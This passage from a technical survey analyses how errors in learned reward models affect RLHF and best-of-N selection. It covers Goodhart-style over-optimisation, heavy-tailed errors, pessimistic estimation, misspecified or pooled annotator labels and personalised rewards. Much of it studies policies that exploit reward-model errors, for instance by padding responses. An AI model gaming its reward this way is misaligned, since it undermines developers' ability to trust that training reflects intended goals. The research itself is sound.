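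Errors can come close to this limit. Suppose 0.25% of responses have the worst possible reward, r* = −1, but the reward model gives them the highest score, r̂ = 1. It scores all other responses correctly and below 1. The root-mean-square error is √(0.0025 × 4) = 0.1. With N = 100, there is a 22% chance that the sample contains an overrated response, which is then selected, so the root-mean-square error after selection is 0.94. With N = 1,000, the chance is 92%. Held-out comparisons would hardly reveal the problem, because only 0.5% of random pairs contain an overrated response, while the sampling margin on 5,000 test comparisons is 1.7 percentage points.

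Evenly spread errors do much less harm. If h is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1 and independent of r*, and r* is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3, the average error of the best of 100 responses is 0.08, compared with 0.44 in the example with overrated responses. The root-mean-square error before selection is the same in both cases, so a developer cannot use it to tell them apart.

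A tighter bound is available for the average error. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that the Rényi divergence of order 2 between the best-of-N policy and the reference policy is at most log(N²/(2N − 1)). This divergence is the logarithm of the mean squared probability ratio between the two policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after selection is then at most N/√(2N − 1) times the root-mean-square error before selection. For N = 100, this factor is 7.1 instead of 10.

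These inequalities also bound the loss in r* from selecting by r̂ instead of r*. Among the N responses, let ŷ be the one with the highest r̂ and y′ the one with the highest r*. Since r̂(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y′), the loss is at most h(ŷ) − h(y′). Its expected value is at most √(2N) times the root-mean-square error. For an error of 0.1 and N = 100, this bound is about 1.4. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), earlier analyses of best-of-N described its trade-off between reward and KL divergence but gave no guarantee when the estimated and true rewards differ.

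### Optimisation with a limit on KL divergence

In RLHF, developers usually train the policy to maximise E[r̂] − βK, where K is its KL divergence from the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence also limits how much the average error can grow, provided that large errors are rare enough under the reference policy. Suppose h has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian with parameter s under that policy. The change of measure used in the PAC-Bayes proof gives, for every λ > 0,

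E_policy[h] ≤ K/λ + (1/λ) log E_reference[e^(λh)] ≤ K/λ + λs²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). With s = 0.1, the average error is at most 0.14 at K = 1, 0.45 at K = 10 and 1.0 at K = 50.

Best-of-N selection has a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.6 nats for N = 100. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples where the exact divergence levels off as N grows, while this formula keeps increasing. For s = 0.1, the sub-Gaussian bound on the average error is 0.27 at 3.6 nats, and the bound from the mean squared error is 0.71.

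A developer who knew s could use this bound to guarantee a minimum rise in the policy's average r*. If its average r̂ rose by 0.6 at K = 3.6, its average r* must have risen by at least 0.6 − 0.27 = 0.33. However, s can be much larger than the root-mean-square error. In the example where 0.25% of responses are overrated by 2, the smallest valid s is 0.58, nearly six times the root-mean-square error. From the reward limits alone, the developer can conclude only that s ≤ 2, which makes the bound 5.4 at K = 3.6.

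### Heavy-tailed errors

If no finite s exists, a limit on KL divergence may not limit the average error at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for heavy-tailed errors, whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(λt) · P(h > t) tends to infinity for every λ > 0. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

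Their proof constructs a policy that produces errors above a high threshold t with probability c/t and otherwise follows the reference policy. These rare responses alone add at least c to the average error. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/P(h > t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/P(h > t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to reach a given average r̂ tends to zero as t rises. A policy can therefore reach any average r̂ with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If P(h > t) shrank exponentially, the logarithm would grow in proportion to t and the KL divergence needed would stay roughly constant.

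Kwa and colleagues illustrate this using a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of 1.7. The table shows the KL divergence needed to raise the average error by 1 under that distribution.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above the threshold | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67% | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.067% | 0.0082 |
| 10,000 | 0.0067% | 0.0011 |

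For a Gaussian error with the same standard deviation, the lowest possible cost is 0.17 nats.

If r* itself has light tails, such a policy can raise its average by at most an amount that goes to zero as K does. The policy then has a very high learned reward but is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues note that other policies also score highly, so which one a developer gets depends on the training dynamics. Bounded rewards rule out heavy tails in the strict sense, but not the overrated responses in the best-of-N example.

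Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in practice by measuring the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that gave the best of these sequences as 1% of its responses would have a KL divergence of 13 nats, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although untested sequences could still score higher.

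Light tails are not enough to prevent over-optimisation unless the error is also independent of r*. The policy that maximises E[r̂] − βK has probabilities proportional to

(reference probability) · e^(r*/β) · e^(h/β).

If h is independent of r* under the reference policy, the last factor does not change the distribution of r*. The policy then achieves the same average r* as one optimised directly against r* with the same β, but at a higher KL divergence. Weakening the penalty always raises the average r*. Kwa and colleagues state a limiting version of this result. The last step of their proof is circular, but the result follows directly from the factorisation if the tails shrink faster than any exponential.

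Kwa and colleagues also give an example in which the error h depends on r*. Let r* be standard normal, and let h be zero unless r* lies between −1 and 1, where h is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 2. As the threshold on r̂ rises, the responses that pass it are mostly those with r* in this middle range and large errors. The average r* of the passing responses tends to 1, because responses with r* near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass, though Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. Either way, the average stays bounded, whereas with independent errors it would grow without limit. They suggest that this sort of dependence explains the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

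### Low error with a bad policy

For a fixed set of responses and a fixed data distribution, a small enough error guarantees a good policy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of h, and let μ be the probability of the least likely response in the data. No response can have an error above ε/√μ, because its contribution to the mean squared error would then exceed ε². The policy that picks the response with the highest r̂ therefore loses at most 2ε/√μ in true reward compared with the best policy, and this bound tends to zero with ε.

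This guarantee has no practical value for language models. The best sequence that Kwa and colleagues found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. If the data came from that model, ε would have to be below about 10^(−291) for the bound to be smaller than the range of rewards in the running example.

The guarantee can fail completely at any fixed ε. A response with a probability of ε²/4 or less can have r* = −1 and r̂ = 1 without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. A policy that maximises r̂ always chooses that response.

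A KL penalty makes this failure less likely but does not eliminate it. Suppose the reference policy produces one response with probability one in a million, and that response has r* = −1 and r̂ = 1. All other responses have r* = r̂ = 0, so the root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.002. The table shows how often the penalised policy produces the overrated response.

| Strength of the penalty β | Probability of the overrated response |
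|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% |
| 0.0625 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% |

The policy changes abruptly around β = 0.07, where the penalty of β log(1,000,000) equals the extra score of 1. With capped rewards, a strong enough penalty therefore makes a sufficiently rare response harmless. Without a cap, no fixed β is safe for every reward model, because a response with reference probability q needs a score only slightly above β log(1/q) to receive most of the policy's probability. Its contribution to the mean squared error is about q(β log(1/q))², which tends to zero with q.

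*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that, in general sequential decision problems, a sufficiently low expected error in the learned reward guarantees a low worst-case loss. It also proves that, for any fixed expected error, some data distributions allow a large loss. Similar problems persist when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

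The failures described so far assume a pattern of errors. Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can produce such a pattern when the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward is linear. Their example has one prompt and four responses, and generates labels using the weights w* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | r* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
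| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2 and provide information only about the second weight. Only the remaining one, between responses 2 and 3, provides information about the first weight. Response 2 is worse than response 3 by 1, but it still wins that comparison with probability 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood normally makes the first weight positive. Response 1 then scores higher than response 4, and response 2 scores higher than response 3. The greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest r̂, therefore picks response 1 or 2 and loses at least 1.0 compared with response 4.

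The expected loss is about 0.27 for large n, well above the 0.1 in the theorem. The published proof covers only n > 500, but the theorem also holds for smaller datasets. If response 1 has won at most 80% of its own comparisons, the first weight is certain to be positive after a win for response 2. This condition holds with probability at least 47% for every n, so the expected loss is at least 0.12.

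Pessimistic estimation avoids this loss by taking the uncertainty of each reward into account. It begins with the set of all weight vectors that are consistent with the comparisons at the chosen confidence level. For each policy, it computes the lowest expected reward that any of these vectors gives, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest. For linear rewards, the lowest value is

ŵ·u − f · √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u),

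where u is the policy's average feature vector minus a fixed baseline vector, and f is the bound on the root-mean-square error over the compared pairs. The baseline is necessary because comparisons only determine differences. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

In the four-response example, with response 3 as the baseline and n = 10,000, the second weight has a standard error of 0.02, so the estimated reward of response 4 is typically still positive after subtracting two standard errors. Responses 1 and 2 depend on the first weight, and a single label cannot rule out a weight of −1. Their lowest values are therefore negative, and the pessimistic policy chooses response 4. Response 4 appears in none of the comparisons, but its reward depends on the second feature, in which responses 1 and 2 differ.

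The general guarantee follows from three inequalities. If w* lies in the confidence set, the true value of the chosen policy is at least its lowest value. The lowest value of the chosen policy is at least that of the best policy. The lowest value of the best policy is at most 2f√(u*ᵀΣ⁻¹u*) below its true value, where u* is the vector u for the best policy. So the loss is at most

2f · √(u*ᵀΣ⁻¹u*),

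which shrinks as √(d/n) if the square root stays bounded. This is the coverage premise. The comparisons must cover the average features of the best policy, but they need not cover those of bad policies. If they do not cover the best policy, the same bound limits the loss relative to any policy that they do cover.

In the running example with d = 100, the 95% bound on f was 0.25. If the coverage factor √(u*ᵀΣ⁻¹u*) is 1, the loss is at most 0.5, and reducing this bound to 0.1 requires 1.25 million comparisons. If u* were the feature difference of a typical compared pair, the factor would be about √d = 10 and the bound would be vacuous. The factor can be smaller because u* is an average over all prompts, so differences in opposite directions cancel. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a coverage factor of up to Λ ≥ 2, every method has a worst-case loss of at least order Λ√(d/n),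 provided that d > 6 and n is large enough.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural reward model. They suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect to pessimism, because it keeps the policy close to responses that the data cover. But the two penalties can differ considerably, because the KL penalty depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, while pessimism depends on how uncertain its reward is. Response 4, for example, is rare but has well-covered features. It is also possible for a common response to have features that few comparisons tested.

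### A PAC-Bayes bound for RLHF

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, combine reward error with the sampling error of policy training. They compare the value of the penalised objective that a developer measures with r̂, on m prompts with k responses each, to its expected value under r* on new prompts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In the measured value, the developer clips the log-ratio ℓ between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities to [−τ, τ].

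Let D be the KL divergence from a prior over policies to the posterior that training produces. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the two values is at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ)(1 + 1/√k) · √((D + log(8/δ))/(2m))
- reward shift: ε · √(1 + χ²), averaged over the posterior
- clipping: β times the average amount by which |ℓ| exceeds τ

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution. The factor √(1 + χ²) is the root-mean-square ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under that distribution. This factor is at most N/√(2N − 1) for best-of-N selection from the same distribution.

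Only the sampling error depends on the number of prompts and responses. Suppose a developer measures 1,000 checkpoints on 50,000 prompts with four responses each, then picks one. With a uniform prior over the checkpoints, D is log 1,000. For β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.03. An error of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1 is 0.05 on the scale used here. For a policy as far from the reference as best-of-100, the reward-shift term is then up to 0.35. Using ten times as many prompts reduces the sampling error to 0.01 but doesn't change the reward-shift term.

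The reward-shift term can be exact. In the example with β = 0.0625, optimisation raises the probability of one response from one in a million to 90%. The root-mean-square ratio is about 900, and multiplying it by the error of 0.002 gives 1.8. The policy's actual average error is also 1.8, because the learned reward overrates that response by 2 and the policy produces it 90% of the time.

A developer can reduce this term by collecting more preference labels, or by comparing responses closer to those of the current policy. Tang and colleagues do not derive how fast the term shrinks with the number of labels. They also note that ε typically cannot be observed from comparisons, so the theorem identifies the sources of error but does not give a number a developer can compute.

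The clipping term does not shrink with more data either. Raising τ reduces it but increases the sampling error, which contains the factor 1 + 2βτ. For a fixed policy, the bound is smallest when the share of clipped responses is twice the sampling error divided by that factor. With 50,000 prompts and four responses each, that share is about 2%. Tang and colleagues call this rule a heuristic when the developer sets τ using the same data, because the theorem assumes τ is fixed in advance.

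### Reward gains and the number of comparisons

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that gold reward at first rises roughly as √K, but they found no comparably simple law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the possible responses have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation S, and each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. After n comparisons, no policy at KL divergence K can raise the average reward by more than

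S · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways. First, the reference policy chooses without information about the rewards, so its reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter S, and the KL argument used for the error limits the gain to S√(2K). Second, n comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are candidates for a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about the other responses, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of about 2pn Gaussian rewards, whose expected maximum grows only as √(log(2pn)).

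Aouad and colleagues also show how to achieve a gain of this order. They select about √(2n) responses, compare every pair among them, and rank them by their share of wins. This method works for both noiseless and Bradley–Terry labels. When K and p√(2n) are large, its gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

With p = 1, the data limit the gain to 4.8 standard deviations for 50,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000. Returns diminish this quickly because the model assumes independent rewards, so comparing some responses provides no information about others. If the reward is instead linear in 100 well-covered features, 50,000 comparisons are enough to estimate the rewards of responses that no one compared, so the number of compared responses does not limit the gain.

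The theorem also does not explain why reward declines under over-optimisation. In the construction that achieves the limit, r̂ is the expected reward given the comparisons. The average r* of any policy then equals its average r̂, so allowing a larger K cannot lower the optimised policy's average r*. Reward can decline only if the reward model's errors are larger on the responses the policy favours.

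Their experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold reward over all tested values of N, or over all strengths of an idealised KL-penalised policy called tilting. They fitted straight lines to this peak as a function of √log n, log n, √n and n, using ten dataset sizes for each fit. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each fit explains, for four of the ten settings.

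| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log n | log n | √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The fits clearly rule out growth proportional to √n or n over this range, but they barely distinguish √log n from log n. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, log n fits slightly better with noisy labels, but Aouad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two forms with either type of label. For the two larger models with noiseless labels, their tests favoured √log n.

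The two forms are hard to tell apart because log n only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, √log n is nearly a straight line in log n, deviating from it by at most about 4% of the total rise. Their predictions for larger datasets also differ only moderately. Going from 300,000 to 30 million comparisons would add 59% of the rise observed so far under √log n, and 74% under log n. A curve that eventually levels off might fit as well as either, but it was not among the four forms compared.

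The fits test the shape of the curve but not the size of the predicted gain, because each line has a free intercept and slope. The experiment also does not separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may come mainly from the additional prompts, in which case 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would achieve much less.

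## When the labels do not reflect the intended reward

Suppose a developer proves that a reward model's excess risk is small. To conclude that the model has learned the intended reward, they need three more premises:

1. The labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, so some reward r* generates them.
2. The class of candidate rewards contains r*.
3. Apart from a constant for each prompt, r* equals the intended reward.

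No sample size can make a false premise true. Let r_b again be the best model in the class, and write Δ_b and Δ_I for reward differences under r_b and the intended reward. By the triangle inequality, the root-mean-square errors over the compared pairs satisfy

error of Δ̂ relative to Δ_I ≥ (gap between Δ_b and Δ_I) − (error of Δ̂ relative to Δ_b).

More comparisons shrink only the last term. Suppose r_b generates the labels in the running example with d = 100, but its reward differences are off by 0.5 from the intended ones. At 50,000 comparisons the last term is about 0.14, so the total error is at least 0.5 − 0.14 = 0.36. With unlimited data, the total error is exactly 0.5.

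### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model requires preferences across different pairs to be consistent. If response A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the log-odds add, so A must beat C 69% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, no r* exists, even though the majority preference in every pair fits the order A, B, C. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that a reward exists exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared responses.

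Pukdee and colleagues state an equivalent condition on the dataset. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a random record has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. A reward exists exactly when some positive function h satisfies

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for all compared pairs, and then r* = log h. The condition holds whenever the winner and loser are independent given the prompt. Pukdee and colleagues therefore treat strong dependence, such as a winner made by editing the loser, as a sign that the model may be wrong. This sign is weak, because the winner and loser in ordinary preference data are dependent even when a Bradley–Terry labeller chose between them.

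Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt, so the comparisons form no cycles. Then, for any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reward function that fits them, so the Bradley–Terry assumption cannot be tested on its own. It becomes restrictive once the rewards of different responses depend on shared features.

When no reward fits, maximum likelihood with enough data approaches the Bradley–Terry model in the class that is closest in KL divergence to the true preference probabilities on the compared pairs. This follows from the link between population risk and KL divergence (Pukdee and colleagues' Theorem 5.2), which does not require r* to exist. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, and labellers see the three pairs equally often. The closest model gives all three responses the same reward,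 so it predicts 50% for every pair and is wrong by 10 percentage points each time.

If each response has its own reward, setting the derivative of the risk to zero shows what the closest model preserves. For every response, the sum over its opponents of

(frequency of the pair) × (actual win probability − fitted win probability)

is zero. The fit reproduces each response's expected number of wins, but not which opponents it beats.

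Pukdee and colleagues used this fact to design their simulation with distorted labels. They picked sets of three responses and shifted probability towards A over B, B over C and C over A. Each response gained as many wins against one opponent as it lost against the other, so the closest reward stayed the same. The fits with and without distortion therefore approached the same reward. But with distorted labels, the preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points at 131,072 comparisons, down only from 7.2 with a quarter as many comparisons. Without distortion, the error at 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 points.

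### A label-generating reward outside the class

Labels can follow a Bradley–Terry model whose reward the class cannot represent. Suppose r* depends only on accuracy, but the features record only which response is longer. The longer response has a reward 1 higher in 80% of the compared pairs and 1 lower in the other 20%. It is then preferred 64% of the time, so the best model in the class scores it 0.57 higher in every pair. This model has zero excess risk by definition, yet it ranks 20% of the pairs in the wrong order. If a policy then learns to pad its responses, the reward model will score the padding as an improvement.

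Pukdee and colleagues' general estimation theorem covers this case. Its bound contains two terms that do not shrink with n. The first, which is unavoidable, is the mean squared error of r_b on the test pairs. The second grows with the squared gap between the preference probabilities under r_b and r*. The second term is unnecessary for linear rewards with bounded norm. That class is convex, so the risk cannot initially fall as one moves from r_b towards r̂, and the quantity that the second term bounds in the proof already has a favourable sign.

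### Pooled annotators

A reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still give a reward that nobody intended. Suppose 60% of annotators slightly prefer A, by 1 unit of utility, and 40% strongly prefer B, by 5 units. If each annotator always picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of the labels, and the fitted reward gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But A's average utility minus B's is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. With 50,000 labels on this pair, the standard error of the fitted lead is 0.009, so the developer can be almost certain that A leads even though B has the higher average utility.

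A single pair contains no loops, so the pooled labels follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. But if the designers intended average utility, the premise that r* equals the intended reward fails. They might have intended something else, since average utility only makes sense if units of utility are comparable between people.

This result depends on how annotators choose. If each annotator instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, those with a slight preference often pick the other response. A then wins only 44% of the labels, and the fitted reward is 0.24 higher for B. Label noise can thus carry information about strength of preference, but not enough to fix the problem in general. When the minority nearly always picks B, A still gets the higher fitted reward if the majority's preference exceeds log 5, or about 1.6, however strongly the minority feels.

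Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction they received, which varies when a developer merges labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. In their illustration, a college-admissions chatbot learns mostly from high-income students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then mentions the grant less, which helps most users slightly but harms a few badly.

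With unlimited labels on uniformly random pairs and no restriction on the reward class, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one. This is because, under uniform comparisons, each response's fitted win probabilities must have the same sum as its actual win probabilities, and the fitted sum is higher for responses with a higher fitted reward.

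Under the Borda count, the order of two responses can depend on a third. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. If annotators see all three pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts B ahead of A by 0.31. With only A and B in the dataset, it puts A ahead by 0.41, even though each annotator's preference between A and B is the same in both cases.

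Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from social choice theory to show that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40%, and A comes first.

### Attention-limited labels

Labels can also be misleading when every labeller shares the designers' goals but some differences between responses are hard to notice. For example, a response with a serious factual error that takes an hour to find may win half of its quick comparisons against a correct response. A reward model trained on those labels would then give the two responses equal scores.

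Xing describes such labels by

log-odds that the first response wins = b + a·Δ_I.

The attention a is at least zero and can vary between pairs. The default b represents influences unrelated to the intended reward, such as the order of presentation. Xing motivates the formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the cost of acquiring information against its benefit. But Xing derives the formula only under special conditions and otherwise assumes it.

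If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted reward is a multiple of the intended one, so it orders responses correctly. If the defaults are differences between the two responses in some score, such as the familiarity of their format, the labels still follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly. The fitted reward then includes that score, and no test of fit can reveal the error.

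Attention that varies between pairs can reverse the ranking. Xing gives an example with no defaults and three responses, whose intended rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At one of the scales Xing considers, the labels have the following probabilities.

| Pair | Difference in intended reward | Attention | Better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

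The majority is correct on every pair, but when the three pairs are equally common and the reward of C is set to zero, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward of 0.98 and B a reward of 1.11. The fit reverses the order of A and B because B has the higher Borda count, winning 64% of its comparisons on average compared with 60% for A.

The example assumes that labellers' attention depends on the pair they are comparing, not just on the individual responses. If C had a flaw that was obvious on its own, labellers would also notice it when comparing C with A. The pattern is more plausible if B and C are the same text with one figure changed, while A is organised differently and takes effort to compare with either. The result also depends on how the developer samples pairs. If labellers compared A with B 1.5 times as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first.

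Xing also argues that no other method can recover the intended reward from the labels alone. This is true if defaults are unrestricted, because any reward can then fit any labels with some choice of b. If there are no defaults and every pair gets some attention, the response that wins more often is always the better one. The labels then identify the order of the responses but not the size of the reward differences, because a large difference with little attention gives the same probabilities as a small difference with more. In the three-response example, ranking by majorities gives the correct order, so the Bradley–Terry fit causes the reversal.

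Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. To decide which of two responses is better with an error probability of at most δ, even when the attention and the size of the difference are known and there is no default, any method needs at least

n ≥ 2(1 − 2δ)² / (a|Δ_I| · tanh(a|Δ_I|/2))

labels. For small a|Δ_I|, this is about 4(1 − 2δ)²/(aΔ_I)². With δ = 0.05 and an intended difference of 1, the minimum is 4 labels at a = 1, 325 at a = 0.1 and 32,400 at a = 0.01. A majority vote needs roughly three times as many. If a is zero, no number of labels is enough.

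The number of labels needed to choose among a finite set of possible rewards also has a lower bound that grows as 1/a². Suppose there are a million candidates, and their reward differences on any pair are within 2 of each other. To have an even chance of picking the right one, any method needs at least 13 labels when a = 1 and at least about 1,240 when a = 0.1. These are lower limits, so a developer may need many more.

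Xing looked for inconsistent loops in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two language models. The votes covered 74 pairs of models. Loops that no score could represent accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulated votes that followed a Bradley–Terry model. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008), although the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

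The misfit is small. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the best scores lose about 0.0009 nats per comparison, equivalent to errors of about 2 percentage points in the win rates of evenly matched models. In the running example with d = 100, label noise alone causes about the same excess risk at 50,000 comparisons. The test gives one score to each language model, whereas a reward model scores individual responses. As Xing notes, pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same loops even if voters were paying attention.

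### What unlimited data leave undetermined

Labels can leave some ambiguity about the reward that does not matter for the developer's purpose. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for this. The data are sufficient for a particular use, such as computing an optimal policy, if any two rewards that would produce the same data in the limit of infinite data also give the same result in that use.

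The table shows the results of this test when labellers compare every pair of responses to each prompt and the developer knows which kind of labels they give. The last two columns show whether unlimited labels determine the best response to a prompt and the optimal policy for a given KL penalty.

| Labels | What remains undetermined | Best response | KL-penalised policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always favour the better response | everything except the order | yes | no |
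| Bradley–Terry, known noise scale | a constant for each prompt | yes | yes |
| Bradley–Terry, unknown noise scale | also a common positive factor | yes | no |
| Attention varies by pair, no defaults | everything except the order | yes | no |
| Attention and defaults vary by pair | everything | no | no |

The KL-penalised policy depends on the size of reward differences, so the ranking of responses is not enough to determine it. None of these labels would justify a rule that compares scores between prompts, such as refusing to answer when the best response scores below zero.

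Skalse and colleagues also prove that if two reward functions give rise to the same object, nothing computed from that object can distinguish them. So when two different intended rewards lead to the same label probabilities, no further processing of the fitted reward can tell them apart. A developer needs either different data or an assumption that rules one of them out.

Other types of data leave different ambiguities about the reward. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability. Its expected reward is 1 if both outcomes have reward 1, and also if the first has reward 2 and the second has reward 0, so an expert's choice of actions cannot distinguish these two reward functions. If the first outcome later becomes 90% likely, the expected reward is still 1 under the first function but 1.8 under the second, and the best action may differ. Comparing the two outcomes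 directly would distinguish the functions. Combining sources can therefore remove ambiguities that more data from either source alone would not.

### Rewards for individual annotators

One response to disagreement is to stop assuming that everyone has the same reward. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give annotator h the reward

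r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y),

where the features φ are shared and the weights w_h are personal. The model learns both from labels that carry an anonymous annotator ID. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, which is ordinary logistic regression.

Their generalisation bound treats the number of annotators and the number of labels separately. Scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose m randomly drawn annotators each label k pairs. Let V_w be the average variance of the loss within an annotator, V_b the variance of the average loss between annotators, and g = log(2/δ). For a model fixed in advance, the training loss and the expected loss over the whole population differ by at most

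(1/(3m)) · [ g + √(g² + 18gm(V_w/k + V_b)) ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives this bound for 50,000 labels and δ = 0.05, with standard deviations of 0.2 within annotators and 0.05 between them.

| Annotators | Labels from each | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.006 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.003 |

With 100 annotators, even unlimited labels from each would not bring the bound below about 0.031, because those labels provide no information about people outside the group. For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a newly drawn annotator. But that design gives little information about any individual, so learning personal weights may require using fewer annotators and collecting more labels from each.

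Barreto and colleagues extend the bound to a fitted model by replacing g with log(2N/δ), doubling the result, and adding a small approximation term, where N is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class. For a class of a million models and the same variances, the bound on the excess risk is 0.25 with 100 annotators and 0.036 with 1,000. Their general limit on N grows exponentially in the product of the number of users, the number of prompts, and the square of the number of responses. This is far too large to give a useful bound for language models without restricting the class further.

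In the main experiments, synthetic users liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length. The model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features from about 61,000 examples. With 10 labelled examples from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their preferences. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same examples did not clearly improve its predictions, so learning the features with annotator IDs was important. However, the synthetic users had linear rewards, as the method assumes.

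A more realistic test used existing reward models in place of users. The method matched or beat the ordinary reward model in most cases, but only on examples where at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority. Reward models trained on pooled labels probably also differ from one another less than people do.

Personal rewards solve the 60/40 problem when each response is for one known person. The developer can show A to those who prefer it and B to the others, which satisfies everyone instead of at most 60%. If one response must serve everyone, the developer still needs a rule for combining the rewards. Averaging them assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, because a careless annotator with strong preferences can produce the same labels as a careful one with weak preferences. Personal rewards also do not correct an annotator's consistent errors, such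 as missing a subtle mistake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which developers can use without annotator IDs. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and a wide distribution can signal hidden context. When they applied it to data that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels, it identified responses on which these goals conflict. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training). The method has to rely on patterns across many pairs, because a 60% win rate on one pair could mean either a divided population or a slight preference that everyone shares.

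Other models predict the preference for each pair directly instead of giving each item a single score. They can represent cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot fit. However, they still predict the labellers' choices, including any bias in them.

### Ratings and response times

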